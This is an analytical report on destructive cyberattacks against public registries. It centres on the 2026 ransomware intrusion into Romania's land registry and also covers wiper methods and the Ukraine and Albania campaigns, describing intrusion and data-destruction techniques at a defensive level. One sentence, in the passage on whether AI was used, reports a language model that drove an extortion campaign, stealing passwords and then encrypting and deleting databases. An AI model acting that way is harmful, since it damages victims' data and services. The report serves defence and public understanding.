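# Protecting land, civil and health registries from destructive and automated cyberattacks

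## What public registries hold and how an attack can damage them

A public registry is a state record whose entries have legal or administrative force. Land registers show who owns each plot, civil registers show who was born, married or died, and health registers show who has had which treatment. Many states now hold these records in central databases, and intruders have disabled several of these databases over the past two years. Ukraine's register of property rights was out of operation for a month after a Russian attack on 19 December 2024, according to *Ukraine* (2025), a client note from the law firm Baker McKenzie. Slovakia closed all its land registry offices after an attack on 5 January 2025, and Romania's land registry stopped working in July 2026.

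### What the registers record and who relies on them

A land register records rights over land, and often comes with a cadastre, which records land parcels and their boundaries. In France, the register covers sales, gifts, long leases, mortgages, court decisions about a property and clauses that forbid an owner to sell, according to the European e-Justice Portal's *Land registers in EU countries*.

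A notary checks the land register before a sale to see whether the seller is the owner. A bank checks it before lending, and then has its mortgage entered. Others depend on the register too. Kinstellar's *Ransomware attack on Slovakia’s Real Estate Register causes nationwide outage* (2025), another law firm's note, reports that creditors could not check what a debtor owned, litigants could not register an injunction against a sale, and building authorities could not tell who had a right to take part in a permit case. The outage also disrupted inheritance, bankruptcy and property tax cases.

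Civil registers have a wider reach because many other records draw on them. The United Nations, in its handbook on civil registration, describes registration as the traditional means of giving a person legal identity. Most countries record births, deaths and fetal deaths, marriages and the ways of ending them, adoptions, and the recognition or legitimation of children. Courts, health services, passport offices and the officials who draw up electoral lists use these records. A population register, where a country also keeps one, quickly goes out of date if it stops receiving records of births and deaths.

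Health registers include vaccination records, cancer registers and national files of prescriptions and hospital stays. Few of their entries create a right, but doctors rely on them to avoid drugs that a patient is allergic to, and insurers rely on them to confirm a treatment before paying. Hospitals also report births and deaths to the civil registrar, so a failure in one system soon affects the other. Outages are more urgent than in land registers, because a patient in an emergency ward cannot wait the few days that a house sale usually can.

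### Registers that create rights and registers that record them

Martínez Velencoso explains in *The Land Register in European Law* that European countries have several models of land register. All of them serve to make land transactions secure and predictable, but they differ in the legal effect of an entry.

Germany's land register is constitutive, meaning that the entry is part of what creates the right. Under section 873 of the Civil Code, ownership of a plot passes only when the parties agree on the transfer and the change is entered in the register. The law presumes that the person in the register has the right (section 891), and a buyer may rely on the register unless it contains an objection or the buyer knows that it is wrong (section 892). Mortgages on the same plot rank in the order of their entries (section 879).

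French law starts from the opposite end. Ownership passes by the agreement of buyer and seller alone, and registration, which the French call publication, comes afterwards. Lawyers call this a declaratory system and often say that the register merely gives evidence of the right. The French answers to a questionnaire of the European Land Registry Association, ELRA's *Does registration create rights that prevail over any rights*, go further: the file only indicates rights and has no function as proof. Publication makes a deed effective against third parties, such as a second buyer or the seller's creditors. (Three departments in Alsace and Moselle have a separate land register, for historical reasons.)

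If a German land registry loses one afternoon's entries and restores the previous night's backup, a buyer registered that afternoon will find the seller listed as the owner again. The buyer has a good argument that ownership did pass, and may demand a correction under section 894 of the German Civil Code, a claim that never expires. Until the register is corrected, though, the law presumes that the seller owns the land, and a second buyer who doesn't know about the first sale may be able to rely on that. The code's rules deal with ordinary errors in the register, and it is uncertain how a court would apply them to an entry that an intruder erased.

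A French buyer in the same position still owns the property as against the seller, because the agreement transferred it, but has lost protection against third parties. The French lender is worse off, because a mortgage takes effect only from its date of publication. Losing even a declaratory register can therefore harm banks.

An outage with no loss of data also affects the two systems differently. In a constitutive system, transfers stop. Slovakia has such a system, and Kinstellar thought the standstill left little opportunity for fraud, because nobody could acquire a property right until registration resumed. In a declaratory system, people can go on signing contracts, and a dishonest seller can sell the same house twice while neither buyer can check the register.

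### The layers of a registry system

A notary who files a sale sees only a web form. The registry has several layers behind that form, and what an intruder can do depends on which layers they control.

| Layer | What it does | What an intruder who controls it can do |
|---|---|---|
| Public website | Lets people search, order extracts and pay | Take the service offline or show visitors false pages |
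| Login system | Checks who a user is and what that user may do | Pose as a notary or registrar |
| Application | Applies the registry's rules, for example that only the owner can sell | File false entries that look like ordinary business |
| Database | Stores the entries | Read, change or delete entries without passing the application's checks |
| Virtual machines | Run all of the above; each is a computer simulated in software, and one physical server can run many | Delete or encrypt whole systems at once |
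| Management plane | Lets administrators control all servers, storage and backups | Do all of this from one place |
| Backups | Hold copies for use after a failure | Remove the means of recovery |

Intruders usually enter through an internet-facing system, then move from the first compromised computer to others in the network, which security specialists call lateral movement. Their most important target is the management plane, where administrators can create, move or erase servers from a single place. Anyone who steals an administrator's account can do the same. If that account also controls the backups, an intruder could use it to erase every copy of the registry's data.

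### Data unavailable, altered or disclosed

An attack can make registry data unavailable, alter it or disclose it, and one attack can do all three. Data is unavailable when the people entitled to use it cannot reach it, whether or not it still exists. It is altered when someone without authority changes, adds or removes entries, and disclosed when someone without authority reads or copies them.

In an invented example, Maria sells a house to Tomas for €200,000 in a country with a constitutive register, and a bank lends him €150,000 against a mortgage. They sign on Monday and expect the register entry on Thursday.

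On Wednesday an attack makes the register unavailable, so Tomas cannot become the owner. The contract releases the money only on registration, so Maria goes unpaid and may miss the purchase of her own next home. The bank cannot register its mortgage, and if it has already paid out, it has lent €150,000 without security. Such contracts often set a deadline for completion, and Kinstellar warned its clients that an attack does not automatically extend it. Delay can also cost money in other ways. Dumitrescu (2026) reported in *Romania's real estate market still reeling from major cyberattack* that Romania's outage came just before a rise in VAT on new homes.

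An intruder could instead alter the register while it keeps working. If the intruder replaces Maria's name with an accomplice's before the sale, she cannot sell her own house, and Tomas may pay the accomplice for it. If the change comes a year after the sale, the intruder can replace Tomas as owner and delete the mortgage. Tomas then has to prove his title in court, perhaps against an innocent buyer who has moved in, and the bank finds that its loan is unsecured. Maria may have to find her old papers and testify.

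If the intruder only copies the file, everyone keeps their rights, but the intruder now knows the price, the lender and perhaps the parties' identity numbers. Tomas may get a convincing message with a new account number for his deposit. Maria is an attractive target for fraud because she has just received €200,000, and someone may apply to the bank for a loan in her name.

The harm from disclosure depends on how much of the register was already public. In most of France, anyone can ask for the names of a property's successive owners and the prices they paid. In Alsace and Moselle, anyone may search by property, but according to the European e-Justice Portal, only certain professionals and people with a court's authorisation or an enforceable claim may search by a person's name. Someone who steals a copy of the whole register can sort it by name and so avoid that limit. Thefts can also be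 small. After an attack on Greece's cadastre in July 2024, the responsible ministry put the loss at 0.00059% of the data, none of it citizens' personal data, according to Protothema's *Ministry of Digital Governance*. Civil and health registers hold far more confidential information, such as diagnoses, and restoring a backup does not undo its disclosure.

Silent alteration can be the worst of these harms because it is hard to notice. When an attacker empties a database, the registry sees the loss at once, shuts the system down, finds the last good copy and knows roughly what is missing. A false entry among ten million true ones sets off no alarm, so people buy, lend and inherit on the strength of it, and each new transaction gives another innocent person an interest in the false version. The victim may also face a deadline. In Austria, according to ELRA's *Legal effects of Registration*,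 third parties can object to a registered right for three years after registration, and an owner who has no reason to check may let the period pass.

Backups give limited protection against a false entry because every nightly copy made after the change includes it. A registry that keeps its copies for thirty days has no clean one left after a month. When the fraud is discovered, the registrar must find out which other entries are false. Without an independent check, such as hashes (short fingerprints computed from data, which change if the data changes), the only way to do so is to compare entries with the deeds behind them. The problem is more serious in hospitals, where a doctor who sees a false allergy record may not ask the patient about allergies, as they would if the record were missing.

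Alteration is not necessarily more likely than deletion, because it requires knowledge of how the register works, and owners, notaries and banks hold documents that can expose it. Baker McKenzie and Kinstellar both told property owners to check their entries once service returned and to have their title documents ready. Deletion that also destroys the backups is worse than a few false entries.

### Destructive software and the targets for recovery

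A wiper is software made to destroy data irrecoverably. Ransomware encrypts data so that the attacker can demand payment for the key. In double extortion, the attacker also steals a copy and threatens to publish it, so a good backup can restore the data but cannot prevent its disclosure. Ransomware without a working key destroys data as surely as a wiper does. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* (2026), the yearly report of Google's incident investigators, describes criminal groups that aimed for "deliberate recovery denial" in 2025, meaning that they tried to leave victims unable to restore their systems.

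Dwell time is the time between an intruder's entry and detection. Mandiant found a median of 14 days in 2025, up from 11. It can be much shorter. Intruders had access to the systems of Romania's land registry for 86 hours, according to *Hackerii au avut acces la sistemele ANCPI timp de 86 de ore* (Pană, 2026).

Organisations plan their recovery around a recovery point objective (RPO), the longest period of recent data they accept losing, and a recovery time objective (RTO), the longest outage they accept. An RPO of one hour requires a usable copy at least every hour, and an RTO of two days requires equipment and staff that can restore the system in that time. Different registries need different values. A land registry can perhaps tolerate a short closure, but it can hardly accept losing even one afternoon's entries where their order decides whose mortgage comes first. A hospital may have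 to work from paper within minutes of an outage, so its RTO is the more urgent of the two.

Suppose a register takes 5,000 entries every day and makes a backup at midnight. An attack destroys the database and the service stays down for ten days.

The number of lost entries depends on the age of the newest usable copy:

entries lost = entries per day × age of the copy in days

If a registry records 5,000 entries a day, spread evenly, and backs up every midnight, an attack just before midnight destroys almost 5,000 entries and one at noon destroys 2,500. A nightly backup therefore cannot meet a recovery point objective (RPO, the maximum acceptable data loss measured in time) much shorter than 24 hours. The number of delayed entries depends only on the length of the outage, so a 10-day outage delays 5,000 × 10 = 50,000 entries.

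The late entries are more numerous than the vanished ones but easier to deal with, because the people affected know about the delay and still have their applications. People whose entries vanished may hold a confirmation from the registry and not know that anything is wrong, so the registry has to find them through its mail, its payment records or the notaries' files.

Delays continue after the service returns. Suppose the staff can process 6,000 entries a day if they work hard. New business takes up 5,000 of those, which leaves 1,000 a day for the 50,000 delayed entries and the 5,000 lost ones. Clearing the backlog takes another 55 days. The registry could meet an RTO of ten days and still leave some users waiting more than two months.

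The loss can be far larger if the intruder went unnoticed for some time. If the intruder was inside for 14 days and could have altered entries, the registry may trust only a backup from before the break-in. That puts about 70,000 later entries in doubt, even though last night's backup is intact. The outage could also last longer than ten days. Dumitrescu (2026) reported in *Romania’s land registration application e-Terra restarted after ransomware attack* that Romania's system was down from mid-July until a staged restart began on 11 August. At 5,000 entries a day, a four-week outage would delay 140,000 entries.

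## How an intruder took down Romania's land registry in 2026

Romania's land registry stopped working on Tuesday 14 July 2026. The National Agency for Cadastre and Land Registration (ANCPI) keeps the land register and the cadastre together. Its staff work in them through an application called e-Terra, as do notaries, lawyers and surveyors. An intruder had entered the agency's network the previous Friday through the login system of its payment site. By Monday the intruder controlled the management plane, and used it to encrypt servers and delete about 100 virtual machines. The central property database seems to have survived, but hardly anyone could use it for four weeks because the attack had disabled the systems around it.

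Most of the known detail comes from an interim technical analysis, numbered T66, that Romania's National Directorate for Cyber Security (DNSC) issued on 22 July. Hulea, an IT consultant, summarised it in *The ANCPI attack*. Rescana (2026), a company that assesses suppliers' security, set it out day by day. Iorgoveanu (2026) compared it with the government's version of events in *Government "cosmeticizes" the IT disaster at the Cadastre*, published in the newspaper Bursa. The three accounts agree on the course of the attack and differ on a few details. DNSC has an interest in how the attack is explained, since it is responsible for civilian cybersecurity in Romania and had not inspected the cadastre agency, according to Stan (2026) in *INVESTIGAȚIE Directoratul Național de Nesecuritate Cibernetică*.

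### From the payment site to the management plane

ANCPI's payment site, ePay, authenticated users through an internet-facing login platform. DNSC dated the first intrusion to 10 July at 15:23:57. The intruder exploited a flaw in the platform that had been public since 2021, and the US cyber agency CISA had issued an alert about attacks on it in July of that year. An update would have fixed it. *Atacul de la ANCPI a exploatat o vulnerabilitate cunoscută din 2021* (Pană, 2026) reported in September that Parliament had received the full chronology, with the old flaw as its main finding. DNSC also linked the intrusion to a second flaw, in mapping software, and Rescana treats that link as an anomaly in the analysis.

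The intruder got in through a software flaw, then used passwords to move around inside. The intruder could therefore have entered even if every notary had changed their password the week before. Early reports said the intruder had simply logged in with stolen passwords. Filip (2026), in *INVESTIGAȚIE Atacul cibernetic care a blocat o lună piața imobiliară din România*, found that passwords of ANCPI staff and of people who used its applications were exposed online before the attack. DNSC's director, Dan Cîmpean, mentioned both known flaws and leaked credentials, according to The Record's *Romania races to restore land registry after cyberattack disrupts property market*. Rescana also stressed the passwords at first, but corrected its account after DNSC published the analysis.

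On Saturday 11 July the intruder found an application server whose management interface did not require a login. They used it to run their own code and decrypt administrators' passwords, and they turned the ePay server into a base for attacks on other machines.

On Sunday the intruder broke into the agency's source code repository, which also had an unpatched flaw from 2021, and into its network monitoring systems. Monitoring systems are attractive targets because they need access to almost everything they monitor. One of ANCPI's monitoring systems could run commands on other machines, and another stored passwords in a form that an intruder could turn back into readable text. The intruder also installed remote-control software disguised as an ordinary system process. ANCPI had antivirus software on its employees' computers but none on the servers that DNSC examined. Antivirus software on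 the servers might have caught the disguised program, although such software misses some threats.

On Monday 13 July the intruder logged in as an administrator to the management plane, the system that controls every server, from ePay's virtual machine. A payment site like ePay has no reason to connect to that system. Segmentation, which divides a network into zones and restricts traffic between them, would normally prevent such a connection, but DNSC found the network almost unsegmented. ANCPI's administrators had also used the same passwords on several devices and services. The privileged accounts had no second login factor, such as a code from a phone or a hardware key, so a stolen password was enough to log in.

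Segmentation was probably the more serious gap. The management software was so old that its maker no longer supported it, so an intruder who could reach it but lacked the password might have exploited a flaw instead. If the ePay server had been unable to reach the software, the intruder would have needed another route to it before using either a password or a flaw.

Once in control, the intruder listed all 1,083 virtual machines, ran ransomware on several of the physical servers that hosted them, and deleted about 100 machines and some backup files. Encrypting the files on one physical server can disable every virtual machine stored there. Antivirus software inside the virtual machines would have been little help, because the ransomware ran underneath them. ANCPI needed backup copies that its own administrator accounts could not delete. DNSC had no tool to decrypt the files and found none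 in public sources, so ANCPI had to rebuild from the copies that remained.

ANCPI's staff detected the attack at 05:45 on Tuesday 14 July, more than 86 hours after the entry and following a weekend. (The agency's notification to DNSC gave the date of detection as 13 July.) The detection was faster than Mandiant's median of 14 days, but it is little evidence of good defences, because the intruder had already begun destroying servers.

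The firewall in front of ePay kept its connection logs for only seven minutes. By the time anyone looked, its record of the break-in had been gone for more than three days. Longer retention would have given staff a chance to notice the first steps and investigators a fuller record, though it would not have blocked the intruder. The missing logs also weaken the later assurances about stolen data, because a finding of "no evidence" is less reliable when much of the evidence was not kept.

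### What the intruder destroyed and what they copied

On 20 July the security newsletter Risky Business reported that a hacker had wiped Romania's entire land registry database. Two weeks later, CERT-EU's *Cyber Brief 26-08* (2026), a monthly bulletin from the EU institutions' cybersecurity service, gave a more limited account, in which the attacker wiped the registry's systems and backups after an extortion attempt failed. CERT-EU noted that the bulletin reflects public sources rather than its own position. The security company ThreatLocker traced the account of failed extortion to unnamed sources quoted by Risky Business and advised readers to treat it as "reporting, not forensics".

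The Romanian government gave a very different account on 27 July. Its *Comunicat de presă* (Guvernul României, 2026) acknowledged that attackers had encrypted and deleted part of the virtual infrastructure that hosted the agency's applications. But the government said that the central database of properties and rights was unaffected, that there was no evidence the attackers had reached it, and that its integrity was confirmed "at this moment".

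DNSC's findings support much of the government's account of the property database, but they also show losses that the government played down.

| Part of the system | Destroyed or disabled | Copied by the intruder |
|---|---|---|
| Central property database | No damage found | No proof of access |
| Virtual machines | About 100 of 1,083 deleted, others encrypted | One, the domain controller, although Rescana describes this as an attempt |
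| Backup files | Deleted, extent unclear | No copying reported |
| ePay user accounts | Payment site offline | About two million records |
| Source code | No separate figure | Code for e-Terra, payments, maps and the register of street names |

There is strong evidence that the property database survived. It ran on dedicated database hardware, so deleting the virtual machines would not have erased it. ANCPI also periodically copied it to a centre in Brașov, according to Actualitatea prahoveană's *Raport DNSC după atacul cibernetic la Cadastru*.

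The government did not explain how it had confirmed that the records were unaltered. Comparing them with the copy in Brașov could reveal changes made since the last replication, but a false entry made earlier would appear in both. There is no sign that the intruder forged any titles, and someone who wanted quick money had little reason to. Still, a published description of the checks would have been more useful to owners and banks than an assurance.

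The claim that nobody read the database is the least certain. DNSC thought it unlikely that the attacker held data from it, and noted that the screenshots the attacker published showed no access to it. This is some evidence, because someone selling stolen data has good reason to show the most valuable part. But the intruder had administrators' passwords and had reached most of the network, and the logs were poor.

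The theft of ePay's user records is much better established. DNSC estimated that the intruder had extracted about two million records containing names, email addresses, identifiers and password hashes. Many of the addresses were personal Gmail and Yahoo accounts, so the records seem to belong to the public rather than staff. A thief can recover some of the passwords by computing the hashes of millions of likely passwords and looking for matches. This finds short and common passwords quickly, especially if the site used an old hashing method. The government did not disclose which method ePay used.

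On 20 July Cîmpean had still found no evidence that personal data had been stolen, although he acknowledged the loss of some user credentials. Two days later, DNSC described the two million records. Yet the government's statement of 27 July left it to the investigation to establish whether the attack had affected users' data at all, and advised users to change their passwords as a precaution. Iorgoveanu called this an indirect admission. The criticism seems fair, because anyone who used the same password for ePay and email needed to know that it had probably been stolen.

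The most dangerous item for the agency itself may be the domain controller, the server that holds the accounts and access rights of everyone on a network. DNSC found a command to send a copy of it to a server outside the agency. Hulea and Iorgoveanu treat the theft as confirmed, while Rescana writes only of an attempted copy, perhaps because the command shows that a transfer began but not that it finished. ANCPI has to assume that it finished. An intruder with a complete copy would have unlimited time to try to crack the staff's passwords, so the agency needs to replace all of them.

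A far higher count of deleted machines, 1,000 virtual servers, appeared in September in the web address of *SRI spune că a anunțat criza de la Cadastru* (Novacovici, 2026), an article about a hearing on the attack. The figure is probably left over from an earlier headline, and the current one omits it. A few days before, DNSC had dismissed another press report on the attack as containing nothing new, in a statement carried by Curierul Național's *DNSC face precizări privind informațiile apărute în spațiul public* (2026).

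The number 1,000 is close to 1,083, the number of machines the intruder listed in the management plane, so someone may have confused the machines the intruder could reach with those deleted. The 1,000 could also include machines that encryption had made unusable. DNSC's figure of about 100 deletions comes from a technical investigation and is better supported. e-Terra was down in either case, so users would have noticed little difference.

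### Who did it, and whether they used AI

Cîmpean thought the attacker wanted money. Someone using the name ByteToBreach claimed responsibility and advertised ANCPI's data, including internal databases and the source code of e-Terra, on an underground forum. Cîmpean described ByteToBreach as an initial access broker, a criminal who breaks into poorly protected systems for profit, often to sell the access to others. He saw no state behind the attack and suspected the broker was in Algeria. The Israeli security company Kela has linked the name to a person in Oran, Algeria, but the Romanian authorities have not verified the link. A person who claimed to be the hacker apologised to Romanians in an interview with Euronews Romania and added, "I don't sell this data to just anyone." The Record could not confirm that this person was the hacker.

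DNSC classed the attack as double extortion. It is less clear whether the intruder destroyed the servers because ANCPI refused to pay, as Risky Business's sources say. The encryption and deletions happened on 13 July, and staff detected the attack early the next morning. For a refusal to have prompted the deletions, someone at ANCPI would have had to receive and reject a demand before the agency noticed the intrusion. That is possible if the 13 July date in the agency's notification is right, or if the intruder deleted more machines later. A simpler explanation is that the intruder deleted the machines to put pressure on the agency or to make recovery harder.

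No published account of the attack reports any use of AI. CERT-EU's bulletin covers several AI-driven attacks from the same month, including one in which a language model drove an extortion campaign that gathered passwords, then encrypted and deleted databases, but its entry on Romania mentions nothing similar. That doesn't rule AI out, because commands from a person and commands from a model can look the same in a log, and ANCPI kept few logs. But nothing in the attack required AI. "It wasn't a very complex attack," Cîmpean said. The intruder took four days and used flaws that had been public for five years and passwords that worked on more than one system.

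### Four weeks without e-Terra

ANCPI first described the outage as a major technical incident. On 15 July it confirmed a cyberattack and called the result the largest technical interruption in its history (Zamfir, 2026, *Atac cibernetic la Cadastru*). The agency's email, the national agricultural register and the map portals that town halls use were also down.

Romania's land registration is fully digital, so the offices could not switch to paper. They could not register new transactions, process pending applications or issue the extracts that people need to sell a home or register a mortgage. *Atacul cibernetic asupra ANCPI* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Schoenherr și Asociații, lists notarial authentications, mortgage loans, building permits and the approval of cadastral surveys among the activities that stopped.

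The outage did more harm because VAT on new homes was about to rise from 9% to 21%, and many buyers and developers had hoped to complete their sales first. On a new home priced at €100,000 before tax, the increase comes to €12,000. Unless the state or the seller covered the increase, a buyer who was ready to sign in mid-July could lose more from the delay than from any theft of data.

The agency decided to move its applications to the government cloud, a central computing service for state institutions, instead of rebuilding them in place. On 20 July it expected to finish the move by that Wednesday. The same day its director, Laurențiu Blaga, said that nobody had broken into the citizens' database in e-Terra, but he did not answer when asked about the return of the applications, according to Ionescu (2026), in *Șeful Cadastrului dă asigurări că „n-a fost spartă baza de date”*. A week later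 the work was still going on, and the government would no longer give a completion date. Technicians had planned to finish on 26 July, but they stopped at 03:00 as a precaution and resumed on the morning of the 27th.

Some of this delay was necessary to do the job properly. Several teams were rebuilding parts that depended on one another, and three bodies had to test their security independently: DNSC, the state's Special Telecommunications Service and Cyberint, the cyber centre of the domestic intelligence service. The government also promised continuous monitoring, as well as network segmentation and a second login factor for all privileged accounts, both of which ANCPI had lacked at the time of the intrusion.

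To reopen sooner, the government also chose to restart e-Terra in its existing version and update it afterwards. Iorgoveanu objected that a new data centre does not repair vulnerable code or replace stolen passwords, and that the agency could be bringing its weaknesses with it. The objection has some force because the intruder had copied source code and could search it for new flaws. But every extra week kept the property market shut, and as far as DNSC could establish, the flaws behind this attack were in the surrounding systems, not in e-Terra itself. Restarting the old version behind better defences was defensible if the tests were thorough, but the test results are not public.

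E-Terra came back at 15:00 on Tuesday 11 August, 28 days after the outage began. *Aplicația e-Terra a fost repornită parțial* (Ilie, 2026) reported that it was at first open to the staff of ANCPI and its local offices, among others, and that land registry extracts were still unavailable. The market therefore did not fully reopen that afternoon.

Other services stayed offline much longer. According to Rescana, the map portal, the MyEterra site, the owners' register, the database of property titles and an older register of deeds were still down on 13 September, 61 days after the attack became known. ANCPI has not published a date for restoring full service.

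## How wipers and other destructive attacks work

The intruder in Romania's land registry encrypted some servers and deleted others. Attackers have other ways to destroy data, and the victim's chance of recovering it depends on the method. A specialist can sometimes recover most of a disk, but in other cases the victim can restore the data only from a backup.

### Ways of destroying data and what survives them

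A disk holds the contents of files in numbered blocks, along with an index of which blocks belong to which file. When someone deletes a file, the computer usually removes only its entry in the index. The contents stay until the computer reuses the space, so an investigator can often recover them, according to *Cybersecurity* (2022), a survey of the field. (Many solid-state drives clear such blocks soon afterwards, which makes recovery less likely.)

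A wiper can prevent this by overwriting the blocks with zeros or random data. On a modern drive, one pass is enough, according to the same survey. Solid-state drives are a partial exception because they tend to write new data to fresh cells and erase the old ones later. *From Cyber Threat to Data Shield* (2025), a paper on secure deletion, cites research that found 4% to 75% of the old data still present after an overwrite. Extracting it takes laboratory work on the chips, and the recovered register would have many gaps. It might help settle a few disputed entries, but no registry could reopen using it alone.

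Overwriting is also slow. At 200 megabytes a second, a 10-terabyte hard disk takes about 14 hours, and somebody may switch the machine off before then. Many wipers therefore overwrite only small but vital parts of the disk: the index, the partition table (which records how the disk is divided into sections) or the boot record (which starts the operating system). The machine seems unusable, but most of its data is still there. A specialist can rebuild the missing part or search the blocks for recognisable files.

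Encrypted data is unreadable without the key. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, recognises deleting the key as a way to erase encrypted disks before disposal, and calls it cryptographic erase. If a registry encrypts its disks to protect against theft, an intruder who can delete the keys can make the whole register unreadable in seconds, so the keys need backups as much as the data does. Whether erased data can be recovered depends on who tries. NIST's *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* (2025), a draft of the same guidance, defined erasure as making access infeasible "for a given level of effort".

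Deleting a virtual machine removes the large files that serve as its disks. Staff can restore the machine quickly if the storage system holds an earlier snapshot that the intruder has not deleted. Without a snapshot, specialists can search the physical disks for leftover data, but other virtual machines share those disks and soon write over the free space.

Intruders do not always need destructive software of their own. Windows lets administrators encrypt a disk or run a program on every computer in an office, and an intruder with an administrator's account can do the same.

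| Method | Layer hit | What remains | Usual route to recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overwriting files or disks | The stored data | Nothing useful on hard disks, fragments on some solid-state drives | Backup |
| Damaging the index, partition table or boot record | The disk's map of its own contents | Most of the data | Rebuild the map or search the disk for files |
| Encrypting and discarding the key | Files or whole disks | Unreadable data | Backup, or occasionally a mistake in the encryption |
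| Deleting virtual machines | Storage behind the physical servers | Remains of disk files, for a short time | Snapshot or backup |
| Misusing administration or encryption tools | Any of the above | Depends on what the tool did | As above, or a recovery key that the intruder overlooked |

An attacker can combine several methods. In July 2026 Microsoft described GigaWiper, a Windows program that gives its operator three ways to destroy data. According to SC Media's *Microsoft details GigaWiper destructive backdoor assembled from older tools* (2026), it can overwrite the physical drive and its partition table, overwrite the Windows drive several times, or pose as ransomware and encrypt files with a key that nobody can recover.

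### The wipers used against Ukraine in early 2022

Official investigations have made two campaigns from 2022 the best-documented attacks of this kind on governments. The first began on 13 January, six weeks before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, when attackers released a wiper called WhisperGate on Ukrainian government networks.

Zero Day's *Dozens of Computers in Ukraine Wiped with Destructive Malware in Coordinated Attack* describes how WhisperGate, which was disguised as ransomware, destroyed data. The malware first replaced the boot record with a ransom note asking for $10,000 in bitcoin, which stayed hidden while the computer was running. It then downloaded a second component that corrupted files. Finally, the attackers forced the computer to shut down, and the note appeared when someone switched it on again. Paying the ransom could not recover the data, which was already gone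 by then.

The order of the steps affected what victims could save. Kitsoft, a company that built websites for many government agencies, found overwritten boot records and shut down its systems to stop the attack from spreading. Zero Day suggested that perhaps only the first stage had run there. If so, the files were probably still intact. Kitsoft chose to rebuild from scratch.

Accounts of the attack's scale differ. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Five Russian GRU Officers and One Civilian Charged* lists twelve Ukrainian bodies whose networks came under attack, among them the State Treasury, the Judiciary Administration and the Motor Insurance Bureau. Shortly after the attack, the Ukrainian cybersecurity official Victor Zhora confirmed wiping at only two agencies. One lost seven workstations, and the other lost both workstations and servers. The two counts are compatible, since a wiper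 can reach a network without destroying much, and investigators may have found more damage later.

Zhora did not consider the two agencies critical, comparing their losses with what would follow if Ukraine lost "any register or any state-scaled database". The insurance bureau came closest to that. Zero Day's *What We Know and Don’t Know about the Cyberattacks Against Ukraine* reports that someone deleted data from the bureau's public portal by hand, but the databases behind it survived and staff restored the portal from a backup. Ukrinform's *Personal data of Ukrainian citizens not affected in latest cyber attack* reported that the intruders had not penetrated the register of motorists' personal data. The system's layered structure protected the register, as layering later protected Romania's central property database.

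The attackers also stole data, including patients' health records, and replaced dozens of government websites with a warning to Ukrainians to "be afraid and expect the worst". US prosecutors think the purpose was to frighten the public.

More wipers followed around the time of the invasion. CISA and FBI's *Destructive Malware Targeting Organizations in Ukraine* (2022), first issued on 26 February, covered WhisperGate and HermeticWiper. By the end of April, CISA (2022) had added technical details of IsaacWiper and CaddyWiper. Defenders who could recognise one of these programs could not count on that to stop the next.

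### Fourteen months inside Albania's government network

Iranian state hackers entered an Albanian government network in May 2021 but did not start destroying it until July 2022. They got in through an unpatched flaw in SharePoint, Microsoft's software for sharing documents, according to FBI and CISA's *Iranian State Actors Conduct Cyber Operations Against the Government of Albania*. They read and copied email for about a year. In May and June 2022, they explored the network, gathered passwords and moved to other machines.

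In July they launched an encryptor, which spread from a print server to a list of other computers. It left a ransom note in each folder, and the desktops displayed a political message against the Mujahedin-e Khalq (MEK), an Iranian dissident group with a large camp in Albania. When the government's defenders began to respond, the hackers turned to a wiper. Over about eight hours they connected from one government server to many other machines and erased those machines' disks. The wiper used a legitimate commercial disk driver that can bypass some of Windows' protections.

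It is unclear whether the hackers had planned the wiping or improvised when the defenders reacted. The FBI and CISA link the wiping to the defenders' response, but Microsoft, which investigated for the Albanian government, describes ransomware followed by a wiper as a common tactic of Iranian state groups. The wiper's main file is timestamped 15 July 2022, the day of the attack, which could fit a hurried change of plan. But programmers can fake such timestamps, and a group that had planned the wiping might also have prepared a fresh copy that day.

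The encryptor was carelessly written. It encrypted only the first megabyte of each file, so more than 99.99% of a 50-gigabyte database would have remained readable. A typo also disabled a script meant to delete Windows' recovery copies and stop backup programs. Ransomware victims should therefore keep the encrypted disks and have a specialist examine them, even if the files look lost.

Microsoft found that the attempted destruction affected less than 10% of the environment, yet websites and public services went down. Attackers later deleted about 9% of the virtual machines at Romania's land registry and encrypted others, and the registry stayed shut for four weeks. The share of machines destroyed is a poor guide to how long an outage lasts, because many services depend on a few shared systems.

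Microsoft attributed the attack to Iran with high confidence. It observed attackers operating from Iran and thought different teams had carried out the break-in and the destruction. The wiper had the same licence key as ZeroCleare, a wiper from a 2019 attack on a Middle Eastern energy company, and the encryptor carried a digital certificate that had signed only 15 other known files. The certificate is the better clue, because researchers had already publicly described the 2019 wiper and its key, so an impostor could have copied the key. Microsoft also pointed to the messages, which closely imitated earlier attacks on Iran. This evidence is weaker because an impostor would imitate them too, but it is consistent with the technical findings.

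On 7 September Albania blamed Iran publicly and broke off diplomatic relations. Iran's foreign ministry called the decision "unfounded", as Zaimi (2022) reports.

### Wipers in 2025 and 2026

Russian groups have kept using wipers against Ukraine. Sandworm deployed two, Zerolot and Sting, between April and September 2025, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Russian Hacking Group Sandworm Deploys New Wiper Malware in Ukraine*. Western governments identify Sandworm as a unit of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service. Its targets included government bodies and energy, logistics and grain companies. ESET, the Slovak security company that found the wipers, thought the aim was to weaken Ukraine's economy. ESET's summary lists only the victims' sectors, so it is unclear whether any of the government bodies kept a public register. The clearest recent attack on state records is still the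 one on Ukraine's registers in December 2024.

Attackers still prepare well in advance, as they did in Albania, though usually for less time. Sandworm's victims include a Ukrainian grain logistics company. Two groups linked to Russian interests took part in that attack, which began on 16 July 2025 and went unnoticed for two months before the company lost its data, according to The Insider's *GRU-linked hackers wiped data at Ukrainian grain company after two-month intrusion* (2026). Around the end of 2025, attackers targeted Venezuela's energy sector with Lotus Wiper. The Record reported signs of months of preparation, including a focus on old versions of Windows that suggested the attackers knew the networks well. The wiper removed the machines' recovery mechanisms before overwriting their drives, according to the security company Kaspersky's site Securelist.

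Wipers have also spread to countries and groups with little history of them. On 29 December 2025 attackers struck energy companies in Poland, where investigators found a wiper called DynoWiper. Moutos (2026) notes in *Under the Hood of DynoWiper* that both ESET and Poland's national response team linked the activity to Russian state-aligned groups. The same day, an attack shut down a steam turbine at a plant that heats the homes of about 50,000 people, according to CERT Polska's *Follow-up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident*.

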